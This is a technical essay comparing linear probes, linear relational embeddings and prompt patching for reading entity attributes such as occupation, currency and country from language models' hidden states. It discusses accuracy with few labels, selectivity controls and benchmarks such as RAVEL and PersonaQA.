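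## Which method is more accurate when labelled examples are few?

In GPT-J, the probe of Ghandeharioun and colleagues correctly identified a country's currency for 17.7% of passages, compared with 51% for patching. The probe's training set is so small that some answers never occur in it, and the rest have too few examples to show which of the hidden state's 4,096 numbers matter. The linear relational embedding (LRE) of Hernandez and colleagues largely avoids both problems because it gets its map from the model's own weights.

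### Answers the probe has never seen

A classifier can return only labels from its training set, so its accuracy on new entities cannot exceed the share whose answers also occur in training.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of this ceiling for currencies. The released dataset has 30 countries, and Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, report an average of 1.3 countries per currency in it, which makes about 23 currencies. The 2024 experiment used 83 passages, with at most five per country, so it covered at least 17 countries, with 14 currencies. Wikipedia mentions most countries often enough to supply all five passages, so 17 is a reasonable guess.

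If 17 countries use 14 currencies, most currencies belong to a single country, and a probe can't predict a currency that is missing from its training data. The most likely exception is the euro. If four countries use the euro and the other 13 each have their own currency, a probe can get at most the four euro countries right. Very occasionally all four fall in the same third of the data, so the expected ceiling is about 23%. If instead three currencies belong to two countries each, six countries have a partner, but about 29% of the time the partner is in the same third and so missing from the training data. The expected ceiling is then about 25%.

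The probe's score of 17.7% means it got about three countries right, out of about four that it could have. Patching scored 51%, twice the probe's ceiling, so even a probe that reached the ceiling would have scored lower. The released data allows at most about 21 countries with 14 currencies, which would raise the ceiling to between 38% and 47%, still below patching's score.

These estimates assume that all the passages about a country were in the same third of the data, as the probe's score of zero on capital cities suggests. If they weren't, nearly every answer would have occurred in training, and 17.7% would be a much worse result for the probe.

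More generally, let $\pi_a$ be the share of entities whose answer is $a$. With $N$ training entities drawn at random, the expected ceiling is

$$C(N) = \sum_a \pi_a \left[1 - (1-\pi_a)^N\right]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that at least one training entity has the answer $a$. The occupation relation has 821 people and about 31 occupations. If all occupations were equally common, the ceiling would be 23% with eight labelled people and 96% with 100. Some are surely more common than others, which raises the first figure and lowers the second. The chief executive relation has 298 companies and almost as many executives, so its ceiling stays near zero for any $N$. The probe's 5% on this relation may come from a few people who run more than one company.

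### More dimensions than examples

Under the same assumptions, the currency probe trained on about 55 passages at a time, from roughly 11 countries. A classifier that distinguishes 14 currencies from GPT-J's hidden states has 57,358 parameters.

A simpler yes-or-no task shows why this leads to errors on new countries. Predicting whether a country uses the euro means finding weights $w$ with $Xw = y$, where the rows of $X$ are the training states and $y$ is the vector of labels. This gives 55 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which nearly always have infinitely many solutions. Two solutions can differ along any direction perpendicular to all the training states, and there are at least 4,041 independent directions like this. The state for a new country will usually have a component along some of them, so the two solutions can disagree about that country, and the training data gives no reason to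 prefer either one.

Regularisation provides a reason. Weight along a direction that no training state contains adds to the penalty without improving the fit, so the best solution has none. It must be a weighted sum of the training states:

$$w = \sum_n \alpha_n h_n \qquad\text{so that}\qquad w \cdot h + b = \sum_n \alpha_n\,(h_n \cdot h) + b$$

A regularised probe therefore scores a new country by how closely its state resembles the states in the training set. This is sensible, but the resemblance depends on everything the states encode, including continent, language and how the sentence continues. Eleven countries are too few for the probe to learn which similarities have to do with money.

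The probe also needs a penalty strength, $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too large, the probe predicts the most common currency for nearly every country, and if it is too small, the probe relies on accidental features of the training countries. Choosing $\lambda$ well requires held-out labels, which leaves fewer for training.

### A map computed from derivatives

LRE starts from what the model itself does with an entity state. Let $s$ be the state for Miles Davis at a middle layer, and $c$ the prompt that asks which instrument he plays. Let $o$ be the final-layer state from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute some function $o = F(s, c)$. This function is not linear, but near a given state $s_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it:

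$$F(s,c) \approx F(s_0,c) + J\,(s - s_0), \qquad J = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big|_{s_0}$$

The Jacobian $J$ is a table of derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which one number in $o$ changes when one number in $s$ changes. In GPT-J, $J$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries.

A single expansion is only accurate near $s_0$, so Hernandez and colleagues average over eight examples of the relation:

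$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big[F(s_i,c_i) - J_i s_i\big], \qquad \mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

The output matrix then turns $\mathrm{LRE}(s)$ into token scores. LRE is therefore a vocabulary projection with a relation-specific map applied first, and this map lets it target a particular attribute, which plain projection cannot do.

Hernandez and colleagues include the constant $\beta$ because the averaged derivatives underestimate how much $o$ changes when one entity replaces another. On four relations they measured, the true change was 2.5 to 4.3 times the estimate. For GPT-J they use $\beta = 2.25$ for every relation, which raised LRE's average agreement with the model from 43% (with $\beta = 1$) to 59%. Because they test only facts that GPT-J completes correctly, this rate is also LRE's accuracy. With $\beta = 0$ the output is the same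 for every entity, and it still matched the model 17% of the time on average.

Rohweder and colleagues apply $\beta$ to the subtracted term as well, and the map can then be rewritten in a form that shows what it does:

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_i F(s_i, c_i) + \beta\,\frac{1}{8}\sum_i J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

The first sum, called the anchor, is the average answer state of the eight examples. The second sum adjusts the anchor for the new entity. If $\beta$ is too small, the anchor dominates and the map returns much the same answer for every entity.

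LRE uses the labels only in its prompts. The prompt for each example lists the other seven subject–object pairs, so that the model is more likely to answer in the right format. Everything else comes from the model's weights. A regression fitted to eight examples infers its map from eight pairs of vectors, while LRE averages eight complete Jacobians.

### LRE against other linear readouts

Hernandez and colleagues compared LRE on GPT-J with other linear ways to get from $s$ to $o$. Vocabulary projection uses $s$ unchanged. Translation adds a constant vector, the average of $o - s$ over the examples. They also fitted a linear regression from $s$ to $o$ on eight examples, and applied LRE to the subject's embedding before any layer had run.

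LRE at a middle layer matched the model most often for all four types of relation (factual, commonsense, linguistic and bias). It agreed with the model more than 60% of the time on almost half of the 47 relations. The version using the embedding did much worse, so the words in the name alone do not explain the result.

LRE's advantage over the regression shows how much the derivatives help when labels are scarce. But Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer for each relation by how well LRE could edit the model's output there. If the regression read the same layers, that choice favoured LRE. They also did not test a classifier or prompt patching.

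The 2024 patching experiment also used GPT-J, so a rough comparison is possible. LRE gave the right sport for 78–81% of athletes, depending on the wording of the prompt, while the probe averaged 54% and patching 46%. These figures exaggerate LRE's lead, because LRE's comes from a chosen layer and the other two are averages over all 28 layers. The comparison with the probe is clearer for capital cities, where LRE scored 84–87%, patching 62% and the probe zero. The probe had never seen the answers, so choosing a layer for it would not have helped.

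The order reverses for companies' chief executives, where patching scored 48% and no linear method got above 6%, although GPT-J can name the chief executives of dozens of the companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the set of possible names is too large for the model to encode linearly at one layer, so the model may compute the answer over several layers. Patching's higher score fits this explanation, because the layers after the insertion still run.

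### Which relations a linear map can read

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the LRE experiment on OLMo-3-7B, a 2025 model, for the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities. The table shows some of their results. The last column is the share of subjects for which LRE's answer matched the model's top answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

| Relation | Subjects per answer | LRE matches the model (%) |
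|---|---|---|
| Professional sport | 63.6 | 95 |
| Native language | 30.6 | 92 |
| Occupation | 26.5 | 71 |
| Star constellation | 11.7 | 47 |
| Landmark in country | 9.2 | 80 |
| Country currency | 1.3 | 40 |
| Country capital (fewer than ten test subjects) | 1.0 | 88 |
| Person's father | 1.0 | 7 |
| Company CEO | 1.0 | 5 |

The number of subjects per answer limits how accurate a classifier can be, but it is only weakly related to LRE's results (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.06). For example, LRE does very well on capitals and fails on chief executives, although both are nearly unique to their subjects.

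Rohweder and colleagues looked for the difference in the entity states. Their readout, the entity lens, projects each entity's state into the vocabulary using derivatives computed from a few reference entities of the same type, under a prompt that doesn't mention any relation ("{} is known for"). They then checked how highly the model's answer for the relation ranked. The median rank was about 7 for capitals, 550 for occupations and 32,000 for chief executives. Across the 28 relations, the lens score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with LRE's results, compared with 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models.

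One proposed explanation is that LRE works when the answer is already prominent in the entity's state before anyone asks for it. The evidence is a correlation, across 28 relations, between the lens's predictions and how often LRE matches the model, but it does not hold at the extremes. For gender, LRE matched the model more often than the lens predicted, probably because there are only two possible answers. The lens could still give someone with few labels a hint about whether LRE will work before they collect any.

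Another of their experiments tested the anchor and the entity adjustment separately, using 22 countries where the capital is not the largest city. They combined the anchor for "capital city" with the adjustment from "largest city", and this mixed map named 12 capitals correctly, as many as the original map. The reverse combination named 8 largest cities correctly, compared with 12 for the original. The anchor apparently supplies most of the information about which relation is being asked about, which may be why a few examples are enough.

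First-token scoring inflates some of these results. On universities, LRE matched the model 59% of the time, but for 54 of the 91 people the model's answer was just "University".

Obscure names cause a different problem, which would also affect a probe. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top token for his state was "whistlebl", probably because a law firm called Thommessen is known for work on whistleblowing. A few examples like this would do little harm in a large training set, but with only eight examples, one state that represents the wrong entity is an eighth of the data.

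### What more labels add

Hernandez and colleagues found that for most relations, LRE's scores began to level off after about five examples. They used eight because that was the most that fitted on one GPU.

Probes should keep improving for longer as labels are added, but the evidence on entity attributes is thin. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not vary the number of labels, so they have no learning curve for a probe on their relations. The closest results come from probes that classify things other than entity attributes.

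In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to identify which relation a sentence expresses, such as "child of" or "constellation". The probes read the model's internal state just before it generated the second entity. With five labelled sentences for each of five relations, 25 in total, the best probes reached about 90% accuracy on four models with one to eight billion parameters, compared with 20% for guessing. With 16 relations and 80 labelled sentences, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 67% and 72%.

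A linear probe can work with very few labels per class. Selecting 3,000 features per relation before training, using only the labelled examples, limited overfitting. The best features were the outputs of individual attention heads, which beat the full hidden state by about 4 to 15 points. But the task is easier than reading an occupation from an entity state, because the words of the sentence help to identify the relation. When the probe could use only what the heads took from the first entity's last token, accuracy was about 65%.

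They also found that the probes had lower precision for relations with many possible objects. One explanation they offer is that such relations are more generic and harder for the model itself to recognise. Unseen answers can't explain the lower precision, because the probes were classifying relations and had seen all of them in training.

The best comparison using thousands of examples is in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B about the language, tense, subjectivity and truth of sentences, and recorded the probability each model gave to each permitted answer. They then trained linear probes, each on roughly 6,500 to 8,000 sentences, to reproduce those probabilities from the model's hidden state for the sentence without the question.

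At a middle layer, the probe agreed closely with the models on tense and truth, with F1 scores above 0.90. On language, its F1 score was 0.98 for Llama but 0.62 for Gemma. LRE came close to the probe only on truth, where it was slightly better for Gemma and slightly worse for Llama. On the other three attributes, LRE could not approximate the models' behaviour.

This supports the view that a probe becomes more accurate than LRE when there are many labelled examples, although the evidence comes from sentences rather than entities, and the setup may explain part of LRE's failure. Valer and colleagues had to use a different prompt for LRE, and with that prompt Gemma was strongly biased towards answering "Arabic" and "Swahili" on the language task. They also found that LRE was very sensitive to $\beta$.

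Their probe needed no human labels because it was trained on the model's own answers. A researcher with thousands of names and no labels could do the same for occupations by asking the model about each person. This would work only if the model could answer the question in text, and the probe would also learn the model's mistakes.

### Labels spent on choosing layers and prompts

Hernandez and colleagues calculate each LRE from eight examples, but they select its layer with a grid search for each relation and choose $\beta$ by comparing scores across all relations. Rohweder and colleagues tried six layers and six values of $\beta$ for each relation, and picked the best of the 36 combinations using the same subjects they then scored. They acknowledge that their figures are not estimates for new subjects.

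This matters most for the smallest relations. Suppose there are eight test subjects and every combination's true accuracy is 50%. Each combination then has a 3.5% chance of getting at least seven right. If the 36 combinations were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be 72%. The real chance is lower because neighbouring layers give similar answers, but a score of 88% on fewer than ten countries is still weak evidence.

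Eight labels are also too few to pick a good layer reliably. An accuracy near 50%, measured on eight people, has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. With 50 people it is 7 points, and with 100 it is 5. A researcher who used eight labels to choose among GPT-J's 784 pairs of layers for patching would mostly be choosing by luck. It's probably better to use a default. In OLMo-3-7B, layer 17, about halfway through the network, was the best of the six candidate layers for 15 of the 28 relations.

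Choosing the prompt wording also takes data. Rohweder and colleagues tested eight neutral prompts for the entity lens on Qwen3 8B because their original one had worked poorly. The correlation with LRE's results was 0.24 for "{} is" and 0.73 for "Entity: {} is known for". Adding a line break before the original prompt raised its correlation from 0.34 to 0.66. The prompts contained no labels, but comparing them required LRE results for 26 relations.

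Even choosing reference entities can require labels. One version of the entity lens subtracts the state of each reference entity from the state it reads. On 61 French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 when none of the eight reference people spoke French, and 665 when all of them did. A researcher would have to know the reference people's native languages to avoid this problem. A version without the subtraction was much less sensitive to the choice of reference people, with median ranks between 55 and 82.

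When the aim is to match the model, its own answers can replace human labels for choosing a layer or prompt.

### What to expect at 0, 8, 100 and 1,000 labels

Nobody has run patching, LRE and a probe on the same entities with increasing numbers of labels, so the table combines separate experiments. "Measured" means published scores for that relation support the choice, although the scoring rules differ. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from other relations or from the ceiling.

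| Labelled entities | Occupation (about 31 answers) | Chief executive (almost one per company) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Patching (inferred) | Patching (measured) |
| 8 | LRE (inferred) | Patching (measured) |
| 100 | LRE or a probe, depending on the model (inferred) | Patching (inferred) |
| 1,000 | Probe (inferred) | Patching (inferred) |

Without labels, patching is the only one of the three methods that can be used. Its score on occupations is uncertain, but it scored 46% and 72% on the two athlete relations, which are the relations most similar to occupations that were tested on GPT-J.

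With eight labelled examples, a probe for occupations can reach perhaps 25% to 35% accuracy at most, taking into account that some occupations are more common than others. LRE matched GPT-J on 41–46% of occupations and OLMo-3-7B on 71%. Those figures come from tuned layers, so LRE would do somewhat worse with eight labels and a default layer. I still expect it to beat the probe comfortably. I am less sure that it would beat patching, because no study has tested patching on occupations.

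With 100 labels, the ceiling is no longer the main obstacle for occupations, but the probe has only about three people per occupation to train on. Results from Popovič and Färber's probes, which had five examples per class, suggest it would score below 70%. That would be higher than LRE's score on GPT-J but probably lower than its score on OLMo-3-7B. The 100 labels could instead be used to choose a layer for LRE or a pair of layers for patching, which could help more than training a probe.

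With 1,000 labels, or about 32 people per occupation, the probe should be more accurate than LRE. LRE stopped improving with far fewer labels, and Valer and colleagues found it less accurate than a well-trained probe on three of four attributes. Testing this on occupations would require new data because the relations dataset has too few people.

For chief executives, more labels hardly help a classifier, because each new company has a new name to predict. A learned map into the vocabulary can return names it has never seen. But LRE, which is also a map of this kind, scored about 5%, so extra labels would help only if they made it possible to learn a linear signal that the derivatives missed. Patching's 48% relies on any-layer scoring. If using one fixed pair of layers lowered that score as steeply as it did for Li and colleagues, patching would still lead at every number of labels, but most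 of its answers would be wrong.

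## Which method is more selective?

A readout is selective if it succeeds because the attribute is in the hidden state. Prompt patching can identify chief executives who were not in a probe's training data, but its correct answers may come from the hidden state, from information about the name stored in the later layers, or from a lucky guess in one of 28 attempts.

By this standard, a linear probe tested on people it has never seen is the more selective method, mainly because the hidden state is its only source of facts about them. There is less evidence on whether a readout for "country" responds to the country or to something that usually goes with it, such as the language. The directions that linear probes find do badly on this test, and nobody has tried it on prompt patching.

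### Random labels as a control for probes

A probe can score well by recognising each word and memorising its label. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a task that only memorisation can solve. Their probes read the states of ELMo, an early language model, and predicted each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every distinct word and kept it wherever the word appeared. If "cat" drew "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo's states can't encode these invented tags, so a probe has to identify the word and remember its tag. Selectivity is then

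$$\text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes them, because the network learned the random tags almost as well. Restricting the linear probe to ten dimensions hardly changed its accuracy on the real tags (97.0%) and raised its selectivity to 33.0 points.

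The control can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, which would explain that layer's small lead in accuracy even if it doesn't encode grammar better.

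In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still define selectivity this way and take a high value as a sign that the state really encodes the property. For facts about entities, that conclusion depends on how the researcher splits the data. Apart from lucky guesses, a control probe can be right only about items it met in training. If a share $s$ of the test items occurred in training and chance accuracy is $c$, the control's ceiling is

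$$s + (1-s)\,c$$

In part-of-speech tagging, $s$ is close to 1. In a test on unseen people, $s$ is zero, so the control scores about $c$, the chance level, however powerful the probe is. With 31 equally common occupations, $c$ is about 3%, so a probe that got 70% right would have a selectivity of about 67 points whether it had a thousand parameters or a billion.

Testing a probe on unseen entities directly checks what the control is meant to check. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, trained linear probes on the layer 7 states of Llama 2 7B and tested them separately on new entities and on new sentences about the training entities.

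| Attribute | Different values in the dataset | Accuracy on new entities | Accuracy on new sentences, same entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| City: continent | 6 | 96% | 100% |
| City: country | 158 | 78% | 100% |
| City: language | 159 | 60% | 100% |
| Nobel laureate: field | 7 | 82% | 100% |
| Nobel laureate: birth year | 145 | 1% | 100% |
| Verb: past tense | 986 | 0% | 100% |

The last column shows memorisation. Each verb has its own past tense, so the probe scored zero on answers it had not seen in training, as it did with capital cities. Unseen answers can't explain the 1% for birth years, because most years would have occurred in training. The probe had memorised the training laureates' birth years and learned nothing that carried over to other laureates. A random-label control on the same sentences would presumably also have scored close to 100%, which would have exposed the problem.

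#### Shuffling labels within a group

Random labels can still be useful with unseen entities if the researcher shuffles them within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and their labels. The real probes' AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

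For occupations, the groups could be native languages. If many native Italian speakers in the data are footballers, a probe that detects only "Italian" will appear to read occupations. Shuffling occupations among the Italian speakers preserves this correlation, so comparing the probe's accuracy on the real and shuffled labels shows how much it detects beyond native language.

One shuffle gives a noisy estimate. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes for geographic facts such as shared borders, repeats the shuffle ten times and averages the results. For numerical attributes such as latitude, it measures selectivity as one minus the ratio of the probe's error to the control's error, instead of as a difference in accuracy. This is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one whose error equals the control's.

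### Telling country from language

Most cities where people speak Japanese are in Japan, so a probe that detects only the language could do well on countries it has seen. It would go wrong on Montreal, which is French-speaking but in Canada. The RAVEL benchmark of Huang and colleagues is a test of whether a method can find the part of a state that holds one attribute and no others. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and works by swapping part of a state:

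1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the state at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the "continent" part of the state for Paris with the same part of the state for Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The Disentangle score is the average of the two.

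For most of the methods, "part of a state" means a set of directions. If the rows of a matrix $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{Paris}} + R^\top\big(R\,h_{\text{Tokyo}} - R\,h_{\text{Paris}}\big)$$

This replaces Paris's values along those directions with Tokyo's and keeps everything else. The methods differ in how they choose the directions.

| Method | How it chooses what to swap | Score on new entities | Score on new sentences |
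|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | Swaps everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Directions along which states vary most, narrowed down by a classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A dictionary of 16,384 learned features, narrowed down by a classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | Directions whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
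| Binary masking | Individual numbers whose swap changes the model's answer | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Directions whose swap changes the model's answer | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Binary masking, multi-task | As above, with a penalty for changing other attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS, multi-task | As above, with the same penalty | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The ranking leaves out a baseline, a method that swaps nothing. Its Cause score would be near zero, and its Iso score would be the model's ordinary accuracy, which is about 95% on these questions because Huang and colleagues kept entities and prompts that Llama 2 handles well. Its Disentangle score would therefore be about 48. The probe's 48.8 on new entities is hardly better, because disturbing the other attributes lowered its Iso score by almost as much as changing the target attribute raised its Cause score.

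The same probing approach predicted a city's country with 78% accuracy at layer 7. A probe can therefore be accurate on unseen entities and still rely on directions that don't isolate the attribute. The swap is a demanding test for a probe because the model must also use those directions. DAS has an advantage here because its training optimises almost exactly what the benchmark measures, while the probe is trained only on states and labels.

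#### Attributes that resist separation

All five methods that train on labels or on swaps had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. Intervening on one set of directions for continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time.

A sensible model should produce some of this overlap. *SAEBench* (2025), which reuses RAVEL to evaluate sparse autoencoders, gives the example of making a model place Paris in Japan while it still associates Paris with French, which is coherent. Placing Paris in both Japan and Europe would be inconsistent, yet RAVEL would reward it. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be impossible to separate and call the side effects seemingly unavoidable.

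Separation of attributes also depends on the layer. Multi-task DAS could change a city's country fairly reliably from layer 8 of Llama 2, but its Iso score rose from about 0.5 there to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. A probe that scores well at an early layer could therefore be reading a mixture of attributes that later layers separate. Similarly, in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, swapping Gemma 2 2B's whole state at the city's last token failed to isolate the country, with accuracy around or below 50%, while DAS succeeded in the middle layers.

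On Llama 3 8B, multi-task DAS averaged 76.0. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) raised this to 84.7 with a second neural network that takes a description such as "the country of a city" as input and selects which tokens and directions to swap. For cities, the Cause score rose from 55.8 to 70.8 and the Iso score from 77.9 to 93.9.

The experiments by Sun and colleagues also show how a powerful method can appear selective without isolating the attribute. The second network could have earned high Cause and Iso scores by learning to check whether the prompt concerned the target attribute and swapping only when it did, without finding where the hidden state encodes the country. To prevent this, they hid the relevant part of the prompt from the network. Another version, trained on all five entity types at once with matching token choices in both prompts, changed the target attribute in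 only 2% to 22% of cases but still had a Disentangle score of 54.8, because it changed almost nothing.

#### What this means for patching

Like the whole-state swap, prompt patching moves every attribute of Miles Davis into the new prompt, and it relies on the question to select one. A low Disentangle score for the whole-state swap therefore doesn't count against patching, which isn't meant to transfer one attribute alone. However, the decoding model may infer the answer from a related attribute. Patching only the directions that DAS finds for country would reduce this risk, but the method would no longer be training-free because DAS requires training.

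### When the reader is a whole language model

Random labels work less well as a control when the probe is a language model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses a prompted language model as the probe and gives every distinct word a random part of speech, as Hewitt and Liang did. The model scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study by the usual definition, although another test in the study had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the control's assumption that the states can't encode random labels and that a high score on them must therefore come from the probe.

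For facts, a better control gives the source model information that the reader can't have. Li and colleagues did this with PersonaQA, a set of 72 invented people. Each has a country, a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They used other language models to write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these texts. To test a readout, they ran the fine-tuned model on "My name is Mohammad Aziz", for example, and gave the resulting state to a decoder that had never seen the biographies. They built three versions of the dataset:

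- In the stereotyped version, the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the same attributes go to different people, so Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, the names and the attributes are inventions. Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Text only" is the input-only baseline.

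| Version | Method | Country | Sport | Average of six attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Text only | 36 | 22 | 15.2 |
| Stereotyped | Patching | 17 | 40 | 22.7 |
| Stereotyped | Trained verbalizer | 72 | 29 | 32.7 |
| Shuffled | Text only | 2 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Shuffled | Patching | 9 | 24 | 11.8 |
| Shuffled | Trained verbalizer | 3 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Fantasy | All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero scores on the fantasy facts are striking because the source model had learned many of those facts. When Li and colleagues prompted it directly, it gave the right country for 86% of the people and the right music genre for 92%. But the test is harsh because, even if the state for Gravos Brixuna encoded his sport, a decoder that had not been trained on the word "Zephyrball" would have to spell it out from an unfamiliar vector. Ordinary patching avoids this problem because the source model, which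 has learned the word, decodes its own states.

The shuffled version is fairer because the decoder has learned every answer. Given states from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer named the shuffled country 3% of the time and the stereotyped country 94% of the time. It inferred the country from the name and either did not use or failed to find what the source model had learned.

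Li and colleagues attributed patching's higher scores, 24% on sports and 27% on board games, mostly to its 32 attempts. They let an ordinary model answer 32 times from the text alone, without access to the hidden states, and counted a success if any answer was right. It scored 19% on both attributes.

### Patching against a probe on invented people

In the most direct comparison with a probe, Li and colleagues used a larger fantasy set of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The source model learned the facts about all 200. The decoder learned the facts about 160, so it knew the invented vocabulary, and the other 40 formed the test set. The probe was a logistic regression trained on the same 160 people, using one layer-15 state per person.

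The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column comes from a separate run that used hidden states from an ordinary Llama that had never learned any of the facts.

| Attribute | Source model, asked directly | Probe | Trained verbalizer | Patching | Patching, source never learned the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 24 |
| Food | 91 | 38 | 25 | 35 | 38 |
| Drink | 78 | 30 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
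| Music genre | 79 | 20 | 23 | 47 | 42 |
| Sport | 97 | 25 | 15 | 34 | 35 |
| Board game | 79 | 20 | 28 | 43 | 50 |
| Average | 74 | 25 | 24 | 35 | 37 |

Patching beats the probe by 10 points on average and by 27 on music, but there is little reason to credit the hidden states for that lead. The last column shows that patching did just as well with states from a model that knew nothing about these people, so the decoder must have supplied the answers. The two runs may cover different people, because Li and colleagues describe the names in the second run as ones the decoder knew. Even so, a readout isn't selective if its score doesn't fall when the source model lacks the facts.

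Guessing could produce scores like these. With ten equally common answers, one guess is right 10% of the time, and at least one of four independent guesses is right 34% of the time, close to patching's 35%. Any-layer scoring gave patching 32 attempts, which would only need to be equivalent to about four independent guesses to reach that score.

The probe gave one answer per person, so luck explains less of its 25% score. Li and colleagues think its answers are more likely to come from the hidden states than from the probe itself. This is plausible but unproven. A probe that always gave the most common answer would be right for every person with that answer, and they don't report what share of people that was. They also didn't train a control probe on shuffled labels, which would have shown how much of the 25% was above that baseline.

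The probe could probably have been stronger, too. It was trained on about 16 people per answer, with 4,096 dimensions, and Li and colleagues ran its training algorithm for only five iterations, while scikit-learn's default limit is 100. With 40 test people, each score has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference on food (35% for patching and 38% for the probe) is about one person. The tie on country is also weak evidence, because the source model could name the right country for only 20% of the people. I would treat the 25% as a rough lower estimate of what a linear probe can read in this setting.

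### The purple broccoli

PersonaQA shows a decoder filling in facts that the state may not contain. A decoder can also override information from the source sentence. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the hidden state at "broccoli" from sentences such as "Here is a purple broccoli" and patched it into the question "The color of x is green or purple?" The patched model often answered "green".

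The researchers built the test from pairs of colours for everyday objects. For each object, they counted how often different colours appeared with it in a large sample of web text and put the second most common colour in the source sentence. They then separated objects for which the model strongly preferred the usual colour from those for which it had no clear preference. Other tasks covered gender, age and culture, where culture includes the country or religion that a model associates with a person's name. They asked every question twice, swapping the order of the options, and used the term "show rate" for how often the answer matched the source sentence.

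Across four models, the show rate for colours was on average 18.84% lower for objects with a strong usual colour than for other objects (range 11.84% to 28.47%). This is good evidence that the decoder's bias toward usual colours affects its answers, although the comparison is between two different sets of objects. It doesn't prove that the state for "broccoli" clearly encoded the adjective "purple" each time. Attention may have carried over only a weak trace of the adjective, which the bias could easily outweigh.

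#### Subtracting the decoder's habits

Their correction, called BALOR, runs a second prompt next to the patched one. The second prompt contains the ordinary word instead of the patched state ("The color of broccoli is green or purple?"), so its scores reflect only what the model assumes about broccoli. If $l_{\text{patched}}$ and $l_{\text{plain}}$ are the token scores before softmax, the corrected scores are

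$$(1+\alpha)\,l_{\text{patched}} - \alpha\,l_{\text{plain}}$$

Suppose the patched prompt gives "green" a score of 4 and "purple" a score of 3, while the plain prompt, which reflects the model's usual expectation, gives them 5 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$, "green" gets $2 \times 4 - 5 = 3$ and "purple" gets $2 \times 3 - 1 = 5$. "Purple" becomes the answer because the patch raised its score above its plain-prompt score.

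The table gives the show rate averaged over the four models, for the two-option questions.

| Task | Plain patching | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36.9% | 62.7% |
| Gender | 15.5% | 59.2% |
| Culture | 32.0% | 56.4% |
| Age | 56.0% | 67.1% |

Plain patching did worse than chance on three of the four tasks, and the correction helped on all of them. The correction also helped on most tasks when the prompt contained solved examples instead of two options. On the gender task with solved examples, however, instructing Llama 2 to rely on internal evidence worked much better than the correction (82% against 38%).

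The test has a serious gap because the source sentence always names the less usual attribute, so a method that always picked the unusual option would have a show rate of 100%. Gong and colleagues don't include sentences that name the usual attribute, such as green broccoli, which would show whether the correction also makes right answers wrong. One version of the correction reached 98.78% on the age task with Qwen3 4B, which could mean that it reads the context very well or that it is strongly biased towards the unusual answer.

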